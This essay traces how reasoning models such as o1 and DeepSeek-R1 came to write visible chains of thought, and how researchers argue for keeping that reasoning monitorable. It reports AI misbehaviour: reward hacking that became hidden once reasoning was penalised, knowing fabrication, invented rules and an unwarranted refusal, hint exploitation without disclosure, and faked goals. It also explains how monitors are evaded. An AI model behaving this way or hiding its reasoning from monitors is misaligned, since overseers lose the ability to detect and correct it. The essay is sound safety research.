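He illustrated this with a code-breaking puzzle. The prompt gives the model a scrambled text and its meaning, "think step by step", and asks it to decode a second text. The model counts the letters, tries anagrams and tries replacing each letter with another, but none of this works. Eventually it finds that each letter of the message is coded as two letters, whose positions in the alphabet average to the position of the original letter. O and Y, for example, are the 15th and 25th letters, which average to 20, the position of T. The model checks the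 rule on more pairs and then decodes the message, which says that there are three Rs in "strawberry".

OpenAI has not said what it rewarded during this training, including whether it rewarded individual steps. A week after the release, Friedland (2024) wrote in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that observers believed OpenAI had used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. He connected this with the company's 2023 paper on process supervision. On LessWrong, one commenter thought OpenAI had probably used process supervision, another thought it had rewarded only results, and a third thought it had rewarded steps for being useful but not for complying with policy. None of them claimed inside knowledge.

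Remarks by the people who built o1 make it more likely that the model learned to reason mainly from rewards for results. McGrew said that the model learned to guide its own chain of thought and did not just copy how people think, which counts against the theory Friedland reported. Brown attributed the model's backtracking to a "clean, scalable approach" and extra thinking time. Lightman said that the new method beat his team's custom systems, which may well have included the reward model trained on individual steps from his paper.

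The scoring rule in that paper is a further clue. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by the probability that every step was correct. Suppose a model writes nine good steps that each score 0.98 and one bad step that scores 0.05, then notices and fixes the mistake and reaches the right answer. The product of the scores is about 0.04, while a check of the final answer gives full marks. Using the 2023 rule as a reward would therefore have discouraged the backtracking that impressed Lightman, because a model can only backtrack after writing something wrong. OpenAI could have changed the rule or used step scores in a smaller role, such as choosing training examples, so this doesn't settle the question.

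### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

People who used o1 in ChatGPT saw a summary of its reasoning, which a separate model had written. Developers who called o1 from their own programs saw no reasoning at all but paid for every hidden token, and OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 for a difficult request. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's explanation, which has four steps:

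1. If the chain of thought is legible and faithful, OpenAI can use it to "read the mind" of the model, for instance to look for signs that it is manipulating a user.
2. This works only if the model can express its thoughts freely. OpenAI therefore cannot train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users.
3. A chain that nobody has trained in this way may contain material that OpenAI does not want users to see.
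4. OpenAI therefore keeps the chain hidden.

OpenAI said it had also considered user experience and competitive advantage. Willison, an independent software developer, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on o1's reasoning. He called the decision to hide the reasoning "a big step backwards" because developers could no longer see how the model had dealt with a complicated prompt. Brown told his interviewers that he did not think the decision had been contentious, and compared it with keeping a leading model's weights private.

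A company that wanted only to protect its methods would also have hidden the reasoning text, so hiding it is poor evidence that safety advocates influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's decision not to train the text to comply with its policies is better evidence. Lanham had warned in 2022 that such training might teach a model to disguise its reasoning, and OpenAI gave a similar reason on the day it launched o1. In a LessWrong discussion, *OpenAI o1*, one commenter called the decision their favourite detail of the release because it gave the model no incentive to hide deceptive thoughts. But OpenAI probably gave up little by this decision, since a company that has already decided to hide the text for competitive reasons has less need to make it presentable.

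OpenAI read some of o1's chains of thought. It wrote in the o1 system card that it had "long been excited" about monitoring what its models think, but until then could examine only their activations, which are large blocks of numbers from which researchers could extract simple concepts. It described chains of thought as "far more legible by default". The phrase "by default" suggests that the method produced readable reasoning without OpenAI having to design for it.

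As a trial, OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in the reasoning and answers that o1-preview produced for about 100,000 artificial prompts. GPT-4o flagged 180 responses, or 0.17 percent. In 43 of them, o1-preview had made something up and its chain of thought suggested that it knew this. Most of the 43 were answers to requests for references that it had no way to look up. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request.

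The company called the monitor "rudimentary". It was right on 92 percent of a small set of test cases, but the card does not give separate rates for false alarms and missed deception, so the true rate of deception could be well above 0.17 percent. The card also describes the faithfulness of the reasoning as an open question. At the launch, OpenAI had said it might monitor for manipulation in future, and the trial was a first demonstration that it could do so.

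### Training o1 to reason about rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published in December, describes a method that seems at odds with leaving the chain of thought alone. Earlier safety training gave a model examples of good and bad answers, from which it had to work out the rules. Deliberative alignment teaches it the text of the rules and how to reason about them before it answers:

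1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and the model writes chains of thought that refer to those rules.
3. A reward model that knows the rules filters the results.
4. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall them unaided.
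5. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same reward model providing part of the reward.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't trace them. The user has disguised the request by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy on helping people break the law and decides to refuse. The user sees only a one-sentence refusal.

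In the system card's tests, o1 avoided unsafe answers to a difficult set of harmful requests 92 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o. It was also slightly less likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Some of the improvement may come from o1's greater ability rather than from this training.

OpenAI calls the method "a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision". This is the only clear confirmation that it used any process supervision on o1, and the form is very different from Ought's because nobody grades the individual steps. The model learns to imitate whole chains of thought that a model wrote when given the rules. OpenAI presents the fact that people don't have to label these chains as an advantage.

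In September OpenAI wrote that it could not train "any policy compliance" onto the chain of thought. Three months later it described fine-tuning the model on chains of thought that discuss its policies. The two statements are compatible only if the first refers to rewards. This fine-tuning gives the model examples of what to consider, but it does not penalise the model for writing down a bad intention, and such a penalty is the pressure most likely to teach it concealment. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the reward model in the last stage of training receives the chain of thought or only the answer. If it receives the chain of thought, OpenAI was rewarding reasoning that looked compliant.

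Even without such rewards, the fine-tuning could make monitoring harder. A model trained to write a paragraph about policy before it refuses may still write one when something else determines the answer. The trial monitor did catch a more obvious fault in 91 of the 180 flagged responses, where o1-preview had invented a rule and withheld information to follow it. Inventing rules may be a side effect of training a model to recall them from memory. One user who asked for help with a study plan for a Chinese university received a refusal with no explanation, because the model's reasoning had classed writing the plan as a form of academic "doping". An observer who saw only the refusal would not have known the reason for it.

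Ideas also moved from capability work to safety work, as with deliberative alignment. Jason Wei, Hongyu Ren and Hyung Won Chung, three of o1's foundational contributors, co-wrote the paper on it, and OpenAI presents the method as an example of using gains in capability to improve safety.

### How o1 compares with what Ought asked for

| Ought's proposal | What is known about o1 | Match |
|---|---|---|
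| People can understand the steps | The chain of thought is mostly ordinary language | Largely |
| People choose the steps, or at least approve the plan | The model learns its own strategies through reinforcement learning | No |
| Each step receives only the information it needs | One model sees the whole problem and everything it has written | No |
| People supervise the steps directly | Unknown for problem-solving; for safety rules, the model imitates filtered examples | Partly, at most |
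| Nobody trains the parts together for the final result | Training improves one network, probably for its results | No |
| People can inspect the work | OpenAI can; users get a summary or nothing | Only inside the company |

Readable steps are the only feature o1 largely shares with Ought's design, and OpenAI would have got them anyway, because the model had learned to write from human text. El-Kishky describes o1 splitting a hard problem into smaller ones, which sounds like factored cognition, but o1 does this because it leads to better answers, and all the pieces stay in one context.

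The middle rows of the table matter most for judging influence, because isolated steps and separately trained parts would probably have made OpenAI's model perform worse. Ought had written in 2022 that OpenAI preferred to train on outcomes, and as far as outsiders can tell, it still did.

### The objection that o1 made AI less safe

Some alignment researchers thought o1 was a change for the worse. Abram Demski (2024) argued this in a LessWrong post, *o1 is a bad idea*. He had worked at MIRI, whose founders had wanted models to think in readable text, but he objected to how OpenAI got o1 to do it.

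His first argument is that reinforcement learning makes a mistake in defining the reward more dangerous. GPT-4 mostly learned by imitating people, and it interprets requests roughly as people would. If someone asks it for a plan to eliminate cancer, it does not propose killing everyone who could get it. Reinforcement learning instead pushes a model towards whatever earns the reward.

Demski also argues that when a user asks GPT-4 to reason step by step, any improvement in the answer probably comes from what the words mean, because nobody has trained the model to prompt itself in clever ways. OpenAI's training of o1, however, rewards any pattern in the text that leads to better answers. That could be sounder reasoning, but it could also be phrasing that affects the model in ways a reader would miss, and such phrasing could in time become a private language. Demski quotes Andrej Karpathy's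 remark that reinforcement learning is working properly when models "cease to speak English in their chain of thought".

The first reply was that models like o1 may still be safer than the alternative, provided their reasoning stays faithful after training. Another commenter, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said that the answer depends on what the alternative is, and ranked four designs from safest to most dangerous:

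1. A model that has learned mainly from human text, inside a program that organises its work.
2. A model trained to write long chains of thought, with measures to keep them faithful. For example, a second model could reword the chain so that any code hidden in the phrasing is lost.
3. The same model without such measures, so that its chain of thought turns into a specialised jargon.
4. A model that reasons in its activations and does not need text.

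He expected the order for capability to be exactly the reverse, and predicted that companies would work their way down the list while telling themselves that each step was safe. He hoped that enough research on faithfulness, done quickly, could keep them at the second design for some time. He added that faithful reasoning would not by itself give an AI good goals, but would let people notice when they had tried and failed to do so.

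The first design is close to the agents that Christiano had favoured in 2023. It is less clear which design o1 fits. OpenAI kept at least some policy pressure off the chain of thought, a measure of the second kind, but has not described anything like a model that rewords the text.

Others disputed how quickly the language would decay. One commenter thought backtracking draws heavily on what a model learned from human writing, which makes ordinary language hard to discard. A language a model invented for mathematics might also stay intelligible, because its proofs would have to pass an automatic check. Someone replied that Shinichi Mochizuki's supposed proof of the abc conjecture is in a kind of mathematical English and still not very intelligible.

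Demski's critics and supporters also discussed whether process supervision would help. One participant doubted that rewarding the model for reasoning people can understand would be enough, since this would remove unreadable text but not hidden patterns in text that looks fine. Having a second model reword the chain would be a better defence, but only if it varied the wording enough to break up every such pattern.

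Demski probably gave the older models too much credit, since the prompted models that Turpin's team tested in 2023 also left out what had decided their answers. But Anthropic found in 2025 that models could learn to exploit hints without mentioning it, which is close to what he feared. He told his critics that he accepted the argument and agreed that faithfulness research might be the most promising near-term direction.

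The staff who built o1 knew the safety argument well, but they say they wanted a model that could solve harder problems, and they seem to have trained it mainly on results. Safety advocacy is therefore probably not why o1 reasons in text, or why OpenAI rewarded its problem-solving as it did. If advocacy influenced any part of the design, it was most likely the decision to keep policy rewards off the chain of thought so that OpenAI could monitor it. Competitive reasons for hiding the text made that decision easier.

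## DeepSeek-R1 as a comparison case

Many of the people who built o1 knew the safety argument for supervising reasoning, so o1 cannot show what developers would have built without that argument. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, had much weaker links to the argument's advocates. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. Anyone could download the model, and DeepSeek published a paper that described R1's training in more detail than OpenAI had given for o1. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September.

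### What DeepSeek took from safety research

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does not cite Ought, but it cites two process-supervision papers that do, one by Uesato's team at DeepMind and one by Lightman's team at OpenAI. It also cites a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences that Christiano led. DeepSeek uses these papers as sources of technique. It lists step-level reward models among several ways to improve reasoning and says that none of them had matched o1. The paper's stated aim was to find out how far reinforcement learning alone could improve a model's reasoning. The later version includes a long safety evaluation, which tests whether R1 gives users harmful answers but not whether people can oversee R1 by reading its reasoning.

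DeepSeek's researchers already had experience with process supervision. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which DeepSeek counts among its own earlier work, introduced a reward model that scores each step and needs no human labels. Training with it raised a small open model's score on GSM8K from 77.9 to 84.1 percent. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers tried rewarding steps as well as answers because they thought a single final reward might not be enough to guide a model through complex mathematics. DeepSeek was therefore using an idea that safety researchers had helped to develop, but its purpose was to raise scores.

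DeepSeek credits written reasoning to the prompting papers by Wei's and Kojima's teams, who had no safety motive. DeepSeek's links to the safety advocates were therefore indirect, and had more to do with how to reward reasoning than with whether to write it out.

### How R1-Zero came to reason at length

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and gave it no worked examples of good reasoning to imitate. A short template told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Two rules then set the reward:

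- **Accuracy.** A program compared the final answer with an answer key, or ran the model's code on a set of tests.
- **Format.** The model earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the correct markers.

DeepSeek did not score the model's reasoning steps. It also did not tell the model to reflect or to use a particular strategy, because the company wanted to see what would develop without such instructions.

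The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a question, and four are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training makes every token in a correct attempt more likely, including any mistaken steps. If all 16 attempts fail, the question provides no training signal, so the method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds.

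During training, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words that suggest checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became frequent only after about 8,000 training steps. In one algebra problem, the model stopped partway through its derivation, wrote "an aha moment I can flag here", and started again from the original equation.

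These results show that a developer can get long written reasoning without rewarding individual steps or paying people to write down their thoughts. But the template and the format reward required the model to write out its reasoning, so the results don't show that it began doing so unprompted. The base model had also seen plenty of reasoning in its training data. The supplement to DeepSeek's Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describes reinforcement learning as selecting and improving good solutions among those the base model could already produce.

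Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, doubts that the reasoning text reveals much about how the model works. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he points out that the training rewards dead ends along with useful steps as long as the answer is right. He thinks it strange to train a system only on outcomes and then believe it has learned something about the process. The rewards therefore did not specifically encourage R1-Zero to write faithful reasoning, though its reasoning could still be faithful where the model needed it to reach the answer.

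DeepSeek tried step-level reward models while developing R1. It gave them up because steps were hard to define and judge, and because the model learned to exploit the scores.

DeepSeek later found a use for judging reasoning after all. It had left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness is hard to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a verifier to assess proofs and rewarded the model writing them for finding and fixing faults in its own work. Lightman's team had expected process supervision to be more useful where there is no answer key. DeepSeek arrived at a similar method because it could not make further progress by rewarding final answers.

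### Mixed languages and the reward for consistency

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages, probably because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text. This shows that rewarding answers does not guarantee legible reasoning, although OpenAI had called o1's chains of thought legible "by default". One of Lanham's readers had warned in 2022 that training of this kind would make a model's language drift from ordinary use. R1-Zero is only mild evidence for that warning, since it mixed two human languages rather than developing a private one.

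DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study of the model, likewise describes poor readability and language switching as the faults that the new training addressed. The training had four stages:

| Stage | Training | Effect on the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of long chains of thought | The model imitates readable reasoning in the first person |
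| 2 | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic | A reward favours keeping to one language |
| 3 | Fine-tuning the base model again, on about 800,000 examples | DeepSeek filters out chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests | A reward for harmlessness covers the reasoning as well as the answer |

For the first stage, DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve problems and kept the readable solutions with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. The rewritten reasoning was easier to follow but no longer exactly matched the text that had led R1-Zero to its answers.

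In the second stage, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to the reward for accuracy:

language consistency = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the question is in English and 800 of the 1,000 words of reasoning are English, the model earns 0.8, plus 1 if its answer is right. This puts strong pressure on the model to reason in English, because a right answer reasoned entirely in Chinese would earn 1, the same as a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English.

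To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a much smaller 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, its mathematics scores were about the same, and its programming scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because the reward "aligns with human preferences" and makes the output more readable. It did not report the same comparison for R1, so the loss in performance at full scale is unknown.

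### Readable for whom?

DeepSeek says in the supplement that its reasons for collecting the rewritten chains were "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it resembles a person's thoughts. R1 therefore tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek also concedes that this style may win trust the model has not earned, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects its own engineering. These admissions are better evidence of motive than most launch announcements because they do not flatter the company. Peer review may have encouraged this frankness. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after reviewers commented.

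DeepSeek gave up a little performance to make R1's reasoning readable for its users. The same choice by another company is therefore weak evidence that safety advocates influenced it, unless the company also had a safety reason for making that choice.

DeepSeek departed from the advocates' position in the last stage of training. It judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it judged harmlessness from the whole response, including the chain of thought, to find and reduce harmful content. At o1's launch, OpenAI had ruled out training the chain of thought in this way so that it could monitor the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's choice makes sense for a company that expects users to read the reasoning.

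### How far R1 depended on o1

R1 came out four months after o1. DeepSeek credits o1 as the first model to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought, and compared R1 mainly with it. Even without any details, DeepSeek would have known from OpenAI's success with reinforcement learning that the approach was worth a large investment.

DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's outputs. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using those outputs to train R1. DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers those models had written. Since OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, DeepSeek could not simply have collected them from the product. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one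 of the reviewers, told a Nature reporter that he could not be completely certain, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the method worked without OpenAI's examples.

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024 that predates o1 and so could not have been trained on o1's outputs. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 olympiad qualifier, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. This makes it unlikely that the gains from such training depend on leaked o1 reasoning, but DeepSeek could still have taken the idea from o1.

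The earlier papers suggest that DeepSeek was already heading in this direction. *DeepSeekMath* used group relative policy optimization, including a version that rewarded only final answers, seven months before o1's release. DeepSeek may have lacked a strong enough base model. Its first attempts failed because the smaller models it used repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, and it saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek would therefore probably have built something like R1 without o1, though perhaps later.

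Even if DeepSeek copied the whole idea from OpenAI, safety advocacy would have contributed to R1's written reasoning only if it had contributed to o1's. Accounts from the people who built o1 suggest that safety advocacy did not contribute to o1's written reasoning.

### The reasons other developers gave

Other companies also introduced reasoning models mainly as a way to get better answers. Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, after o1 and before R1, and presented it as an experiment in improving AI reasoning. Alibaba listed unexpected language switching as one of the model's faults because it made responses less clear. In March 2025, Google said its Gemini 2.5 models reasoned before responding, which improved their performance and accuracy.

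The companies differed more over what to do with the text. In May 2025 Google announced summaries of its models' thoughts for developers, which it said would make the models easier to understand and debug. Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold the full text, because a rival that can collect a model's reasoning can save much of the cost of developing its own. In DeepSeek's experiments, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters scored 47 percent on the olympiad qualifier after reinforcement learning, but the same base model scored 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on examples produced while training R1. DeepSeek could not have kept R1's reasoning secret, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can read everything it writes.

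When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it showed users the raw reasoning, partly for a safety reason. Its researchers had used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception. Anthropic also said that the reasoning would help users check answers and was interesting to watch. It had not applied its usual character training to this text, because it wanted the model to be free to think whatever it needed to. It warned that the text might not be faithful and could help people get around the model's safeguards. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began summarising the longer chains of reasoning. Anthropic employed several of the researchers who had argued for overseeing written reasoning, so they may well have influenced how it treated the text. But it introduced extended thinking as a way to do better on hard problems.

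R1 shows that a developer with only indirect links to safety advocates could adopt long written reasoning to improve performance and make that reasoning readable for the benefit of users. Because R1 followed o1, it cannot prove that the advocates were unnecessary, but it makes it less likely that they had a large influence on either choice. Their influence is easier to see in the precautions that DeepSeek did not take, such as excluding judgements about harmful content from the rewards for reasoning.

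## The campaign to keep reasoning monitorable

When DeepSeek trained R1, it checked both the chain of thought and the answer for harmful content. By then, some safety researchers were trying to persuade developers not to reward or penalize the chain of thought during training, so that models would be less likely to learn to hide anything in it. The researchers no longer needed to ask for visible steps, because reasoning models already wrote them.

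Ought had asked for nearly the opposite, direct supervision of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had ranked designs like o1 by safety, explained his reasons in March 2025. He thought that training a model purely on its process was probably fairly safe but would not produce a competitive model. He expected training purely on outcomes to produce a lot of cheating, but people could see it in the chain of thought. He concluded that either method was fine alone and that developers should not mix them. A reader replied that process supervision is safe only if training reinforces each step separately, as in MONA.

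### A private reasoner and a public face

In late 2024 Kokotajlo and Abram Demski discussed a design in a LessWrong post called *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?* It divides the work of a reasoning model among three parts:

1. The "Shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, reads the request and writes a private chain of thought.
2. A paraphraser rewords that text to remove any hidden code.
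3. The "Face" reads the request and the reasoning, and writes the answer that the user sees.

Developers judge the answer for tact and compliance with their policies, but nobody judges the private reasoning for how it looks.

In an ordinary reasoning model, one network writes both the reasoning and the answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that training the answers to look good can therefore change the reasoning too, even if no reward depends on it directly. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and training rewards answers that please users. A single network might learn to flatter in its reasoning as well as in its answers. With two networks, the Face would learn most of the flattery, and the Shoggoth could go on writing that the plan will lose money. An overseer who compared the two texts would see the difference. The separation is imperfect because training still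 favors Shoggoth reasoning that leads the Face to a well-rated answer.

The rewording experiments by Roger and Greenblatt and by Lanham's team had already given the paraphraser some support.

No major developer has said it trained a released model with either idea. The nearest thing in o1 was a separate model that summarised the reasoning for users, but o1 itself still wrote the answers. In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers suggested that developers might supervise only part of the chain of thought, which Kokotajlo hoped was a version of his proposal. In September 2026, Pachocki listed the remedies OpenAI was pursuing and mentioned monitors with direct access to a network's internals, but neither a separate Face nor a paraphraser.

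Demski doubted that leaving the reasoning untrained was a good policy. He argued that companies have a strong financial incentive to do little about worrying reasoning they find in a model, so seeing it might not help much. He leaned towards discouraging other laboratories from following OpenAI's example, though with "very low confidence". He updated his thinking after a discussion with Kokotajlo.

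### What happens when training penalises bad thoughts

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment on this question. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. They compared it to Hanoi in 1902, where people began farming rats because the government paid for rat tails.

One of OpenAI's leading reasoning models sometimes cheated on programming tasks during training, and it often stated its plan in its chain of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". A second language model used to monitor this reasoning caught more of the cheating than one that monitored only the model's actions. Researchers then tried using the reasoning monitor in training, so that the model lost reward when the monitor flagged its chain of thought.

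The penalty led the model to write fewer bad thoughts, and at first this reduction may have been genuine. With more training, however, the model kept cheating, but the monitor could no longer detect it from the model's reasoning. Penalising bad thoughts can therefore remove them from the text without stopping the bad behaviour.

For example, suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40 percent of the time and success earns a reward of 1, so honest attempts earn 0.4 on average. Cheating always earns 1, but the model loses 1 if its reasoning reveals the cheating. A model that cheats openly therefore earns 0, which is less than it would earn by being honest. A model that cheats without revealing it earns 1, so training favours that behaviour most if the model ever tries it.

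One reader objected that the penalty was based only on the model's reasoning, and that a monitor that also read its code might have caught the cheating and made honesty the better strategy. Baker's team had deliberately excluded the model's actions to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning text. The objection is fair for tasks where the cheating is obvious from the finished work. It is weaker where the model reasons at length before a brief decision, because the action alone may not show whether the decision was honest. Another reader noted that this kind of cheating was simple enough for the model to do without thinking about it in text. The experiment therefore provides less evidence about misbehaviour that requires long planning.

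OpenAI recommended that developers not put strong pressure of this kind on their leading models' reasoning. Kokotajlo called the work "basically the first steps along the research agenda" he had sketched, and hoped that Anthropic and Google DeepMind would make similar recommendations. He also said that he was raising the subject in 2023, and that people at OpenAI had speculated since at least then that training away bad thoughts would only disguise them. Lanham had published a similar warning in 2022.

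He was less confident that the recommendation would last. He expected, as he had when he ranked the designs, that most companies would give up readable reasoning for better performance unless they agreed with one another and with governments to keep it.

A programmer in the same discussion gave a commercial reason for optimism. OpenAI's o3-mini kept failing at one part of a task, and the programmer could not see why because OpenAI hid the reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was visible, and the programmer soon saw that the model needed room to write more steps. The programmer switched to Claude for that task, although it was not obviously more intelligent. Such users give companies a reason to keep reasoning readable, but also to polish it.

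### The position paper of July 2025

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, 41 researchers asked the whole industry to keep models' reasoning monitorable. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, six at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one each at Meta, Amazon and the start-up Magic. The 41 researchers included Mark Chen, one of o1's leaders, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as well as Kokotajlo, Roger and Baker. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed the paper separately. The researchers wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

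Korbak and colleagues begin with how developers train reasoning models. If the reward depends only on the answer, training shapes the chain of thought much as it shapes the network's internal activations, changing it only in ways that help produce a good answer. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that developers penalise in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. When users asked older chatbots to think step by step, the reasoning was part of the answer, so it had to look as helpful and harmless as the rest.

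The paper derives an "externalized reasoning property" from the working-memory argument. This property holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks, some of a model's reasoning has to appear in text that people can understand by default. If the most dangerous acts, such as sabotage or copying a model's weights out of a company's computers, need long planning, overseers should be able to see part of that planning.

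Korbak and colleagues caution that some of the reasoning must appear, but it need not be the incriminating part. They add that nobody has shown that the worst harms require difficult reasoning, and that fewer of these harms will require it as people trust AI with more important work, where a single bad action could do great damage.

By mid-2025, researchers reading models' reasoning had caught some models manipulating data or obeying malicious instructions planted in a web page, because the models wrote that they were doing so. They had discovered that some models were only pretending to have acceptable goals, before those models did anything wrong. The reasoning had also helped them identify faulty tests and cases where a model had detected that it was being tested.

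The paper lists four developments that could end this:

- **More reinforcement learning.** Earlier training relied on text that people had written or rated. Rewards for correct answers do not favour readable English, and the language may drift as developers scale up such training.
- **Direct supervision of the reasoning.** This includes rewards for its length, style or content.
- **Indirect pressure.** Training the answers can affect the reasoning. So can people who see the reasoning when they rate answers, or developers who use a monitor to find and repair faulty training tasks over many rounds.
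- **New architectures.** Models that reason in their activations might not need to write any thoughts down.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommended that developers build good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might return to an earlier version of the model. The paper also recommended that a company that chose an architecture without readable reasoning explain the decision in the system card.

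They thought a company might reasonably choose process supervision if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, so they did not ask for an absolute ban on training the text. They also warned that firm promises to preserve the chain of thought in its present form could block better safety methods. This position left room for the kind of supervision Ought had wanted, but also gave companies an easy way to justify an exception.

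One supporter wrote that the paper created common knowledge of the danger but "doesn't commit anyone to anything". The supporter expected companies to face more pressure to penalise thoughts about deception as examples of them accumulated. Penalising them would reduce bad behaviour after release, at least for a while, and avoid embarrassing headlines. A sceptic replied that companies could have a small model summarise the reasoning instead of training it to be presentable. Several companies now publish such summaries. This removes part of the commercial pressure to train the reasoning, but not the temptation to train away thoughts that seem to lead to bad behaviour.

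### Measuring monitorability

Korbak and colleagues had asked for tests, and five months later OpenAI produced a set. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, a monitor reads what a model wrote and tries to predict something about its behaviour. There are three types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed.
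- **Process.** Experts list the few ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used.
- **Outcome property.** Researchers can check for themselves whether the model did something, such as cheat on a programming task, and the monitor has to detect it from the text.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the accompanying research paper, scores the results with a measure called g-mean²:

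g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating and clears 90 percent of honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0 because it clears no honest work. Random guessing scores 0.25.

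OpenAI found that in almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning made the models easier to monitor early on and then changed little. This was reassuring, because Korbak and colleagues had listed more reinforcement learning as a threat to monitorability. But OpenAI noted that two runs could not rule out harm at much larger scales. Monitors did badly on one test in particular, which checked whether a model's reasoning showed that it was telling users what they wanted to hear.

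Model size also affected monitorability. A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking in activations. OpenAI trained a series of models whose amounts of initial training varied about a hundredfold, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, it used more computation when it ran and was slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". Lightman's team had hoped in 2023 that process supervision would spread because its tax was negative. OpenAI now said it might have to accept a positive tax to release powerful models safely. It had trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend.

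OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had relied on a hint. This helped the monitor, but mainly when it could read the new chain of thought as well as the new answer. The models' reasoning contained more disclosures than their answers to the user.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so that other developers could run the tests.

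### Can a model control what it writes?

A monitor is less useful if a model can shape its reasoning at will. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of this ability, which it calls controllability, titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing tests of science, general knowledge and programming, and added an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write it all in lower case. They counted how often each of 13 reasoning models complied.

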